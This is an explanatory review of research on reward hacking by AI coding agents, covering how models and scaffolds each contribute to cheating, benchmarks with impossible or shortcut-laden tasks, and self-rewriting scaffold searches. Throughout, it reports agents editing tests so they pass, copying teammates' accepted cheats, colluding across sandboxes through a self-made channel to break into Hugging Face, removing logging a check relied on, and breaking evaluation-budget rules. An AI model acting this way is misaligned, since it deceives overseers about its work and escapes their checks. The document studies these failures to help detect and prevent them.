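Younesian and colleagues also ran the original kernel on the new inputs and counted a failure against the agent only if the original worked. When agents improved an existing kernel, the result stayed correct in 91 to 100 percent of these cases, depending on the agent and programming language. When they wrote a kernel from scratch, it stayed correct in only 60 to 90 percent, often because the code assumed particular input sizes. The kernels that worked on new inputs mostly kept their speedups, and some groups had larger ones.

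These failures are mostly overfitting. A kernel that handles only the tested sizes may do all the necessary work for them, and an engineer who needs no others might accept it. The prompts asked for at most three versions of each kernel, so the study can't show whether the problem grows across a hundred steps.

Open competitions give a rough idea of how common outright cheating is. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that 3.45 percent of 141,800 submissions to kernel competitions were hacked, with methods that included manipulating the timer. The rate fell to 0.37 percent after they added checks, although neither figure would include any exploits their methods missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 73.8 percent is much higher mostly because it measures something different. They count whole runs that end without a measurable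 real gain, while Baslak and colleagues count submissions that cheat, from people as well as agents. Anyone who quotes either group's figures in a safety analysis should state what was counted.

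## How to tell the model's share of a failure from the scaffold's

Once the engineer knows that the sales-report agent returns stored reports, the company has to decide whether to switch to another model, rewrite the loop, or do both. A transcript of one bad run isn't enough to decide, because it shows only one pairing of model and scaffold.

### Two models, with and without the loop

A factorial test tries every combination of the things that might matter. The engineer takes two models, A and B, and gives both the same slow programs, prompts and tools. In half of the runs, the model writes a single program. In the other half, a loop collects five programs, shows the model the timing log after each one and returns the fastest. These invented figures are the share of runs that end with a stored report:

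| | Single program | Five-program loop | Added by the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Model B | 4% | 40% | 36 points |
| B minus A | 2 points | 30 points | 28 points |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction:

$$(40 - 4) - (10 - 2) = 28$$

The interaction between model and loop would be zero if the loop added the same number of points to both models' failure rates. Model B looks almost as safe as model A without the loop, and the loop looks fairly safe with model A. Only model B in the loop fails often, so neither part alone explains the failure.

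There is no unique way to divide the blame between the model and the loop. Cheating rises by 38 points from model A alone to model B in the loop. An engineer who switches models first and then adds the loop will attribute 2 points to the model and 36 to the loop. In the opposite order, the loop accounts for 8 points and the model for 30. Averaging the two orders gives 16 points for the model and 22 for the loop, which is reasonable but only a convention. It is more useful to estimate how much each repair would reduce cheating. Taking model B out of the loop would remove 36 of the 40 points, and replacing it with model A in the loop would remove 30. These reductions add up to more than 40 because both repairs remove the cheating that occurs only when model B and the loop are combined.

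Selection alone produces some of the interaction. If the loop drew five independent programs and a stored report always won, model A would return one 9.6 percent of the time and model B 18.5 percent. Selection therefore explains the loop's whole effect on model A, but less than half of model B's 40 percent. It accounts for about 7 of the 28 points of interaction. The other 21 probably arise because model B writes stored reports more often once it has seen the timing log. The engineer can test this by adding a third condition in which the loop still collects five programs but hides the log. If model B's cheating falls to about 18 percent, hiding the log will do more good than cutting the number of attempts.

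The size of an interaction also depends on whether we measure it as a ratio or a difference. The loop multiplies model A's rate by five and model B's by ten. If model B had reached only 20 percent in the loop, both rates would have risen fivefold and there would be no interaction as a ratio, but model B's rate would still have risen 8 percentage points more than model A's.

The engineer should judge only the program that each run returns. The loop writes five times as many programs, so counting all of them would make it look worse just for having made more attempts. Measuring an interaction also takes many runs. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the 28-point interaction has a standard error of about 6 points, which is good enough, but a 7-point interaction would need around 250 runs per cell to reach two standard errors.

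### Different weights in similar scaffolds

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted optional shortcuts in three artificial machine-learning tasks. In one, records from the same source appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up much of an answer instead of predicting it. This shortcut raises the public score but fails on a hidden test. Two AI judges found that seven agents took such shortcuts in 57.1 percent of runs. Rates ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments at all in many runs, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

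The Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 ran in Codex and the rest ran in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, so the differences could have come from the models or the scaffolds. *EvilGenie* (2025) avoids this problem in part of its comparison of ten models from three developers by putting every model in a standard scaffold. Prasad and colleagues instead reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode and matched each run to an earlier one on the same data. Cheating rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 (95 percent interval −3.8 to +13.2) and fell by 4.2 points for Sonnet (−11.4 to +3.3). Neither change is significant, and the team concluded that the scaffolds don't explain the differences between models.

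The data are less clear on whether the scaffold affects the two models differently. The gap between the models narrowed by 8.9 points because their rates moved in opposite directions, but if the two errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for that narrowing runs from about −2 to +20 points. For each model, the estimated probability that the scaffold effect is within 15 points of zero is over 99 percent, so a very large effect is unlikely.

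The bigger limitation is that the swap did not vary search pressure. In both scaffolds, the agent had the same instructions to keep editing its solution, score each version, and keep only improvements until time ran out. No code outside the model enforced this in either scaffold. Changing scaffolds therefore changed the tools and formatting but left the search otherwise the same. Going from one attempt to two hundred could have a large effect on cheating even if switching from Codex to OpenCode has none.

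In the same study, the effect of a prompt change did depend on the model. Half of the runs had a prompt that included a rule against leakage and other shortcuts. The rule lowered the cheating rate by 6.2 points on average, but it lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 points and had no significant effect on four of the other models. The average would be a very poor guide for anyone using GPT-5.4 or one of those four.

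*BAITBENCH* compares models that differ in many ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it includes two models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly on examples of good answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Both ran in the same plain loop, calling tools and reading the output until they finished or 15 minutes had passed, with no retries. V3 exploited the evaluation in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four kinds of task, which included searching logs and speeding up programs.

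This is good evidence that weights can matter a great deal when the scaffold stays fixed. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models' later training differed in many ways besides the use of reinforcement learning. The comparison also fills only the "single program" column of a table like the engineer's. A retry loop or a best-of-*n* step might have widened or closed the gap between the two models.

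### Training a model to please its grader

Reinforcement learning may have this effect because the model learns to work out what its grader will reward. This is hard to detect, since a model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of behavior by changing what the model believed.

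They started from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish the work. They broke the promise at these rates:

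| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is also a factorial test, but it varies the stage of training instead of the model, and the belief instead of the loop. The interaction is 62 points. Højmark and colleagues measure differences in log-odds for their wider set of coding tests. On that scale, the difference here is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the late checkpoint is still far more sensitive to the grader.

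The experiment suggests how a model like B could arise, although it did not vary any loop. If a model's behavior depends on what it thinks a grader rewards, a scaffold that shows it a score after every attempt will probably affect it more than other models. A test of single answers with no visible grader could miss this.

The checkpoints came from a training run with no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which pushed both of the early checkpoint's rates well below where they had started, so the differences between rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

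### The same weights in different surroundings

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) evaluates models, mostly from 2025, by keeping their weights fixed and varying much of what surrounds them. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, so any program that passes has almost certainly cheated.

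| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| The same change | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, large codebases | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same change | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one, large codebases | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

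The prompts had very large effects, which differed by model. The option to stop, for example, made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero but also made the models worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the test files read-only preserved performance and kept models from editing the tests, which helped most with models that cheated mainly that way.

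The comparison in the last row comes closest to varying search pressure, and it shows a small effect. If each of ten submissions had an independent 33 percent chance of cheating, about 98 percent of runs would end with a cheat, but only 38 percent did. Repeated attempts by one model on one task are clearly not independent. A model that does not cheat on its first submission usually won't cheat on later ones, so the engineer's estimate for five independent programs is best read as a rough benchmark.

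The small average shouldn't reassure anyone too much. In one run, GPT-5 recognized that a test contradicted itself and submitted honest code, but after five failures it changed the program so that the contradictory test passed. A tester who allowed only one submission would have recorded the model as honest.

Impossible tasks also have limits as evidence. A model can pass only by finding a cheat that works, so allowing more submissions may help a model that was already trying to cheat without leading others to try. Unlike most work, these tasks also have no honest solution. Averaging the results over models hides the interaction between model and scaffold that a factorial test is designed to detect.

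The tasks in Thaman's benchmark can be solved honestly, and there too the environment affected how often models cheated. Protecting the evaluation files, checking each step and restricting what the agents could read cut the average exploitation rate across 13 models from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed. In one case without these protections, o3 found a folder with an index of precomputed answers and copied from it. When the folder was removed, o3 solved the task properly. The weights and the environment both had large effects in this study, so anyone trying to stop the cheating could have worked on either. Making the tasks harder to solve honestly increased exploitation. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 percent, although an increase that small could be chance.

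### Agents that can see each other's work

A scaffold also decides what agents learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems from *ImpossibleBench* with one faulty test each. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Each agent could open a shared record of code from its teammates, in which an automatic check had labeled every entry accepted or rejected. These are the rates of cheating with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record:

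| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate by 77 points and left Opus 5.5's at zero, with no change to either model's weights. This interaction is much larger than the engineer's invented one.

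Even a sentence about the rules had a strong effect on Luna. When Vaid told single agents with an empty record that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that also had an empty record but were not told this.

Vaid mostly interprets an accepted cheat as a sign of permission. In one experiment, Luna agents copied 96 percent of the time when the record contained an accepted cheat, and 68 percent when it also contained a line about an audit reversing the acceptance. But permission can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The record also gave the agents an example of code that passed, which they lacked because honest code could not pass.

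Seeing an accepted cheat influenced agents mostly through the conversation that the scaffold carried forward. When the conversation continued, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. A scaffold that restarts the conversation between tasks might prevent much of this carryover.

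*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in games. When agents kept a memory from one game to the next, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. This doesn't show that the memory caused the later cheating, because the model may have been more inclined to cheat in those runs from the start. Running the same games with the memory erased would separate the two explanations.

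Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted a single cheater. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. This comparison is weaker than the ones with randomly assigned records, because anything that made cheating more tempting in a given problem or round would also have produced more cheating neighbors. The planted cheat did not spread on the second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

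All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The ranking of models may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments varied what agents saw but not how many outputs the code chose from, so they can't show the effect of heavier selection.

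### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorized channel. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days coordinating efforts to get the scorer to accept it.

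The shared channel seems very similar to the record in Vaid's experiments, but the incident doesn't establish that the scaffold caused the attack, because it covers only one combination of model and scaffold. Nobody has published a comparison with the same agents in sandboxes that really were isolated, or with other models that had the same channel. The agents also made the channel themselves, so a reviewer who read only the scaffold's source code might not have found it. That makes it unclear whether the channel counts as part of the scaffold or as something the model did, and in such cases the division can be artificial. The answer hardly matters for repair, since closing the channel and retraining the model are both worth trying.

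A comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. The agents' surroundings evidently didn't determine what each one would do, although we can't tell from one refusal how common refusals were.

METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask how an agent's motives arose from both its training and the conditions of its deployment. Transcripts can suggest answers, but testing them requires safely rerunning the scenario with one thing changed, which only the company can do with an unreleased model.

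Everyday experience with long-running agents has the same gap. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes cheating as quite common when Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 work on very difficult tasks in long-running scaffolds, and attributes it mainly to training that rewards work that is hard to check. This explanation is plausible and fits what Højmark and colleagues found. But the post also describes this as an unusual way to use the models. The tasks were harder than normal, the scaffold ran for longer and people checked in less often, so the account can't separate the habit that training produced from the conditions that brought it out.

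### Scaffolds that contained the answers

Some failures have little to do with the model's weights. Terminal-Bench's organizers removed an agent called OB-1 from the leaderboard because its developers had stored encrypted solutions in the agent's program, for which they later apologized publicly. Another agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test folder during setup, which its developers described as an accident. The organizers removed that entry too and invited the team to resubmit.

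In cases like these, the factorial test should give a clear result. Any competent model would score well with the answers available, and deleting them would remove the advantage. The weights still contribute a little, since the model has to use the answers it finds, but swapping one model for another would not fix the leaderboard.

Terminal-Bench's rules distinguish reward hacking by a model from cheating by the people who submit an agent. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole, and the trial scores zero. Cheating means altering the benchmark or giving the agent information about specific tasks, and Terminal-Bench takes down the whole entry. The ForgeCode agent fetched solutions from the internet and put them in its own notes. Terminal-Bench lists this as cheating but gave it the penalty for reward hacking. ForgeCode begins every task by writing those notes, so the scaffold created the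 opportunity, and perhaps the model chose what to look up. Running ForgeCode with a different model, and the same model without the note-writing step, would give a better idea of which was responsible.

### Why the line between them moves

Developers increasingly train models inside scaffolds, and the weights then retain some effects of the scaffold's loops after those loops stop running. The weights and the scaffold are therefore less separate than we have treated them so far.

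*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, describes training a model to fix software faults inside a scaffold called OpenHands, where it locates the problem, proposes a patch and runs tests. Each round of training uses 16 problems with 64 attempts at each, and the rewards come from running the code. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of attempt that scored better more likely. This resembles best-of-64, except that the selection changes the model's weights. An exploit that appears in one attempt in 64 can therefore become common in the finished model.

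What a model learns in training may or may not carry over to another scaffold. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained copies of one model inside three coding scaffolds. All three copies improved, but their answers grew longer by different amounts, so the scaffold affected their habits as well as their scores. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, practice at repairing code without an agent scaffold also helped the model work as an agent. *AgentSpec* (2026) found less transfer. Training a small bare model on a delivery simulation raised its score from −3.07 to 5.80, but did not automatically teach it to use reasoning and memory modules added afterward.

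The effect can also outlast the scaffold. *PATS* (2026) trained a small model with written advice in its prompt, then removed the advice. The model still did better than one trained without it, although the test covered only two game files. A given model seems able to absorb only so much. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes training new models to imitate a model and its scaffold together. Models the same size as the original failed to match the pair, while sufficiently large ones matched it and eventually did better.

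*ImpossibleBench* found that models mostly cheated more in fuller scaffolds with more tools, and suggests this may be because developers had trained them mainly in such scaffolds. If so, a model that cheats less in an unfamiliar scaffold may do so only because it works less well there. A drop in cheating is more convincing if the model performs equally well in both scaffolds on solvable versions of the same tasks.

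The engineer's four cells show what would happen if the company removed the loop today, but not how model B acquired its habits. Finding that out would require training two copies of one model, the first on the loop's winning programs and the second on ordinary programs, then testing both with and without the loop. If the copy trained on winning programs stores reports even without the loop, the old loop is part of the cause.

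Reasoning models can compare several drafts in their own text, so the "single program" condition may already contain a search. If model B does this and model A doesn't, some of the difference between them comes from search, even though no outside code is involved. The engineer can treat the amount of reasoning as a third factor and test each of the four combinations at a low and a high setting, which makes eight cells.

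More reasoning doesn't always mean more gaming. R1-Zero reasons at length and exploited evaluations much more often than its sibling, but Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found the opposite pattern in a simple boat-racing game. The game is meant to be played by completing laps, but it rewards stepping onto arrow tiles, so a player can collect points by moving back and forth. The researchers didn't tell the models the goal. The reasoning version of a large Qwen model completed laps and scored 48 on a hidden measure of the intended behavior, while the ordinary version scored −9. Telling the ordinary version to complete laps raised its score to 22, but giving it a larger text limit did not help. The ordinary version also did badly on the visible reward, so most of its failure looks like poor play rather than gaming. The two versions differ in their training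 as well as in how much they reason, and only a test that changes the reasoning setting of a single model can separate the two effects.

Outsiders can't always run these tests. If a product sold as "a model" already includes a selection step, a customer who turns off every loop in their own code is still testing the model together with that step, and only the provider can test the model without it.

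## When software searches for a better scaffold

In most of the systems so far, a person wrote the scaffold and the software searched for answers. Developers can also have software search for the scaffold. A coding agent writes a new version, and other code tests it on a set of tasks and keeps the highest-scoring versions. A line may be in the winning program only because the program as a whole scored well, without anyone having chosen it.

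Lin and colleagues treat this as a kind of training. They write θ for the model's weights and φ for the prompts, tools and scaffold code. Ordinary training changes θ. In a scaffold search, a language model reads scores, error messages and logs, then rewrites φ while θ stays fixed. If the sales-report company ran such a search every night, examining the weights would give the same result each morning, even if the agent had started to behave differently.

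### Meta-Harness, step by step

Lee and colleagues published Meta-Harness in March 2026. It works like this:

1. The search begins with a few scaffolds that people wrote. Code runs each one on a set of tasks and saves its source code, scores and full logs in a folder.
2. A coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) looks through the folder and tries to work out why earlier scaffolds failed.
3. The agent writes one or more new scaffolds.
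4. A quick check discards any that don't run. Code outside the agent tests the rest and adds their source code, scores and logs to the folder.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the best scaffolds normally take a final test on tasks the agent has not seen.

A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. The agent can build on any earlier version. In the Terminal-Bench run, the agent read a median of 82 files per round, including about as many logs as source files.

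In text classification, the median scaffold scored 50.0 percent on the search tasks when the agent could read full logs, and 34.6 percent when it had only code and scores. Summaries of the logs barely helped. With the same number of evaluations, the best scaffold from blind best-of-*n* sampling scored 44.2 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the best from the full method. Feedback therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of scaffolds. Deng and colleagues found much the same when they used their loop to speed up programs.

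| Tasks | Comparison scaffold | Scaffold from the search | Did the search use these tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% | Same datasets, different test examples |
| Text classification, nine other datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% | No |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 34.1% | 38.8% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | Yes |
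| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% | Yes |

The classification results are the most convincing. The winning scaffold also added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt as the best hand-designed one. In mathematics, the scaffold looks up similar solved problems and shows them to the model. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held-out, but the search had used one of them. That model gained only 3.0 points, while the other four gained about 5.1 on average, so including it did not inflate the result. However, an ordinary text search over the same solved problems gave 3.4 points of the 4.7-point average gain. The Terminal-Bench gain with Opus is about one and a half tasks out of 89, which the winner's curse could easily produce.

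The agent's notes from the Terminal-Bench run show how such a scaffold develops. The first six rounds all scored below the starting point of 64.4 percent. Two of them combined a plausible bug fix with a new prompt about cleaning up, and the agent concluded from the logs that this prompt had led the model to delete things the task still needed. In the seventh round, the agent left the existing code alone and added about 80 lines that list the available files, programming languages and tools before the model's first call. This became the best scaffold of the run. In the tenth round, the agent cited a result from an earlier, separate search, so counting only the scaffolds in this run would underestimate the selection behind the winner.

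### Earlier systems that rewrote their own code

The idea is older than the current tools. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver," a short program that asks GPT-4 for better versions of a solution and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. The score for an improver *I* was

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big),$$

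where *D* is a set of practice tasks, *s* is a starting solution, *u* is the task's own score and *L* is the language model. So *u* ranks solutions, while *û* ranks the programs that search for solutions.

GPT-4 wrote improvers that used standard search methods, such as genetic algorithms. One of them scored 75 percent on a set of logic problems, compared with 21 percent for the original improver, although the search that produced it had used a different task. This is a supervised, working version of part of Veedrac's paperclip story, in which a model without goals writes the code that turns it into an optimizer. The process needed a capable model, since GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral made their improvers worse.

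Zelikman and colleagues initially used the improver's prompt to limit the number of calls. Later versions of the improver dropped those instructions and included attempts to game the score. This doesn't require intention, because the prompt was part of the program being revised and a version without the limit could score higher. The researchers moved the limits into the description of the score. They also measured how often the generated code attempted to bypass its sandbox, the restricted environment it was supposed to run in.

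*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an archive of coding agents that edited their own source code. In each round, the outer code chose a parent, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent read logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and built it. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent fixed 50 percent of the real software faults it was tested on in the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20 percent at the start, although scores on that benchmark had also guided the search.

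An agent could enter the archive only if it could still edit a codebase, so the search selected agents for their ability to keep modifying themselves as well as for their benchmark scores. Agents could not change the code that kept the archive and chose parents, but they could change some of the other code that measurement depended on. Zhang and colleagues report that one agent removed logging that a check relied on, so logs are a good safeguard only when the search can't edit the code that writes them.

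### How much the search adds

In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve other agents under controlled conditions, keeping GPT-4.1 mini as the model inside the agents being improved. Their summary for the machine-learning conference ICML reports typical gains of 7–15 percent for agents that rely heavily on tools. The best of their configurations raised the average score from 38 to 55 percent on customer-service tasks and from 61 to 73 percent on factual questions. The average score on GAIA rose from 7 to 26 percent, but GAIA had no separate test set, so they apparently used the same questions to choose the winners and to score them. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly improved, even with four times the usual number of evaluations. Most rounds after the first included a change to a prompt, which suggests that the coding agents explored only a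 small part of what they could have rewritten.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models improve scaffolds. Nine models each had up to 48 hours to work on a minimal scaffold around DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could test their changes on 160 tasks, and the final score came from 448 others. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, raising the score from 29.7 to 46.3. Scaffolds that people had built separately for each type of task scored 47.5.

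The overall score gives equal weight to five source benchmarks, two of which involve searching for information. Those two supplied about 13 of the 16.6 points. The starting scaffold had no web-search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol built one. Huang and colleagues had also excluded tasks on which better scaffolds did not improve results. Excluding them makes the models easier to compare, but an ordinary set of tasks would probably show a smaller gain.

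A search over scaffolds also uses many attempts at the tasks, which could instead be used to retry them with the original scaffold. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with equal budgets. When the tests could be used to pick out a successful attempt, five independent attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0 percent of tasks, averaged over three models. The scaffold search solved 79.0 percent if any of its five rounds counted, and 69.7 percent with its chosen scaffold alone. In a second test, the search ran on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a scaffold, and left 34 for the final evaluation. The average score on those 34 was 63.2 percent both before and after the search.

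The result was different in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools while playing, with the same number of moves. Wang and colleagues ran only five rounds on Terminal-Bench and used a different search method from Meta-Harness. Thirty-four tasks are also too few to rule out a gain of several points. Still, searches seem to help most when the scaffold lacks something the task needs, such as a web tool or a way to keep track of a game. If so, a safety test on familiar tasks may show almost no effect from a search that would add a lot of capability in a new environment.

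### Rules that nothing enforces

The VeRO software keeps a coding agent away from test answers and blocks evaluations beyond the agent's budget. Ursekar and colleagues tested what happened without these barriers by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 similar rules in a prompt and letting it improve an agent that answered science questions. GPT-5.4 then checked all 258 of Claude's messages and flagged ten violations, four for looking at test data and six for exceeding the limit of eight evaluations on the training questions.

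Those ten flags cover fewer than ten acts. Once, the agent printed a test question with its answer while checking the data format, and the judge flagged both the command and the output. The budget flags all concern one overrun. The agent counted nine evaluations, decided that a repeated one could count as shared, and gave the same total in later messages. The instructions were also inconsistent. One rule allowed evaluations only on the training and validation questions, but the workflow called for two on the test questions.

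Ursekar and colleagues report no sign that the agent used the answers it saw, and this was only one run, so "cheating," the word in their conference summary, is a little strong. The run still shows that an agent may break a written rule. This applies to other searches too, such as Meta-Harness, which also gives its coding agent written instructions about which files it may change.

### Agents that write their own tests

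In some systems, the agent also writes the evaluator. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, from July 2026, seven models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with the tests that judged those programs, and revised both for ten rounds. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but fifteen of these programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's Pong program scored 1.00 on the model's tests but lost every point when it played the game.

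The hidden evaluation changed how the games behaved, for example by sometimes repeating an action, and the agents could not observe this. These changes explain some of the gap, and tests written in good faith might also have missed them, but they seem unlikely to explain why fifteen programs did worse than random play. Some agents never found a good program, while others found one and then replaced it with a worse version that still passed the tests. Requiring the tests to become stricter over time did not solve the problem, because a strict test can still measure the wrong thing.

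There is a simple limit on how well any such test can work. Suppose $P_+$ describes what the agent sees when a new version is at least as good as the old one, and $P_-$ what it sees when the new version is worse. If α is the chance of rejecting a good version and β the chance of accepting a bad one, then

$$\alpha + \beta \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 when it always distinguishes them. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, only slightly better than flipping a coin. More careful reasoning about the same evidence can't bring the sum below this limit, but new outside evidence can.

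The researchers added a hidden check that compared each new version with the current one and showed the agent only whether the new version had passed. On the game Breakout, four models averaged 7.7 with no protection and 15.4 with the hidden check, with the same number of proposals in every condition. They averaged 13.9 when the system used only the agent's own tests and restored the previous version after a failure, so most of the benefit in this small comparison came from being able to undo a change. The hidden check had a much larger advantage in the main experiment, for example 30.0 against 13.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, but that experiment did not equalize the number of proposals.

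### Two searches, two proxy scores

Suppose the sales-report company has a coding agent rewrite the sales-report agent's scaffold. The inner search looks for fast programs using the timer's score, while the outer search looks for better scaffolds using the average of those scores over, say, ten slow programs. Averaging reduces the influence of luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of a flaw in the timer if the same timer scores all ten.

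One candidate scaffold adds a profiler, and its programs appear 2.5 times as fast but are actually 2.2 times as fast. A second scaffold gives the model tips from the fastest programs so far, including the one that stored its report. The second scaffold's programs appear 17 times as fast but are actually twice as fast. The outer search keeps the second scaffold, so the advice to store the report becomes part of the company's standard prompt.

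Nested search can also make a rare behavior common. Suppose the outer search tests 60 scaffolds on ten programs each, and each inner search runs and times 200 versions of a program, for a total of 120,000 versions. If an exploit appears once in 100,000 versions, an ordinary run of 200 has a 0.2 percent chance of producing it, but the nested search has about a 70 percent chance. The successful program is then saved in the folder that the coding agent reads. If the agent writes the trick into the next scaffold, the exploit may appear in almost every run. Choosing the best of *n* samples can make an output at most *n* times likelier, but that limit no longer applies once a new scaffold has changed the prompt.

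The outer search can also reduce gaming if it selects on a better measure than the inner search does. Srikanth and colleagues selected rewrites of a research agent's scaffold by their scores on private data, so a scaffold that overfits the public data does badly. Over eight days the outer search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. A scaffold built by people scored 0.749. Because the outer search had selected on the private data, Srikanth and colleagues used other benchmarks to test whether the gains carried over.

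A weak outer score can also lead a search to reject good scaffolds. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tested self-improving agents at several stages on tasks based on trading data, with the base model and tools fixed. The agents wrote updates to their memories and skills that would have helped considerably on held-out tasks, but the ones they selected consistently helped less. Gains also tended to shrink when conditions changed. Some current systems may therefore be better at proposing improvements than at recognizing them. If so, a better evaluator alone would make them more capable.

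### Readable code, and a lot of it

Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to see in code than in weights, because a reader can spot a table of memorized answers or a long chain of special cases. This advantage extends the argument that readable steps make scaffolds safer. Their winning scaffolds have roughly 100 to 1,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the longest in a little over three hours and the 80-line change to the Terminal-Bench scaffold in about 16 minutes. Reading all 60 candidates from a run could take 200 hours, but most are never deployed.

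The reasons for the code are harder to review. For combinatorics problems, the mathematics scaffold finds 20 similar problems, cuts them to eight and shows the model three. No person chose those numbers, so there is nobody to ask what would go wrong with different ones. The search logs may contain an answer, but a single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, which would take a person about 500 hours to read. The coding agent's own explanations are much shorter, but they deserve some doubt because the changes it made in its first six Terminal-Bench rounds all lowered the score.

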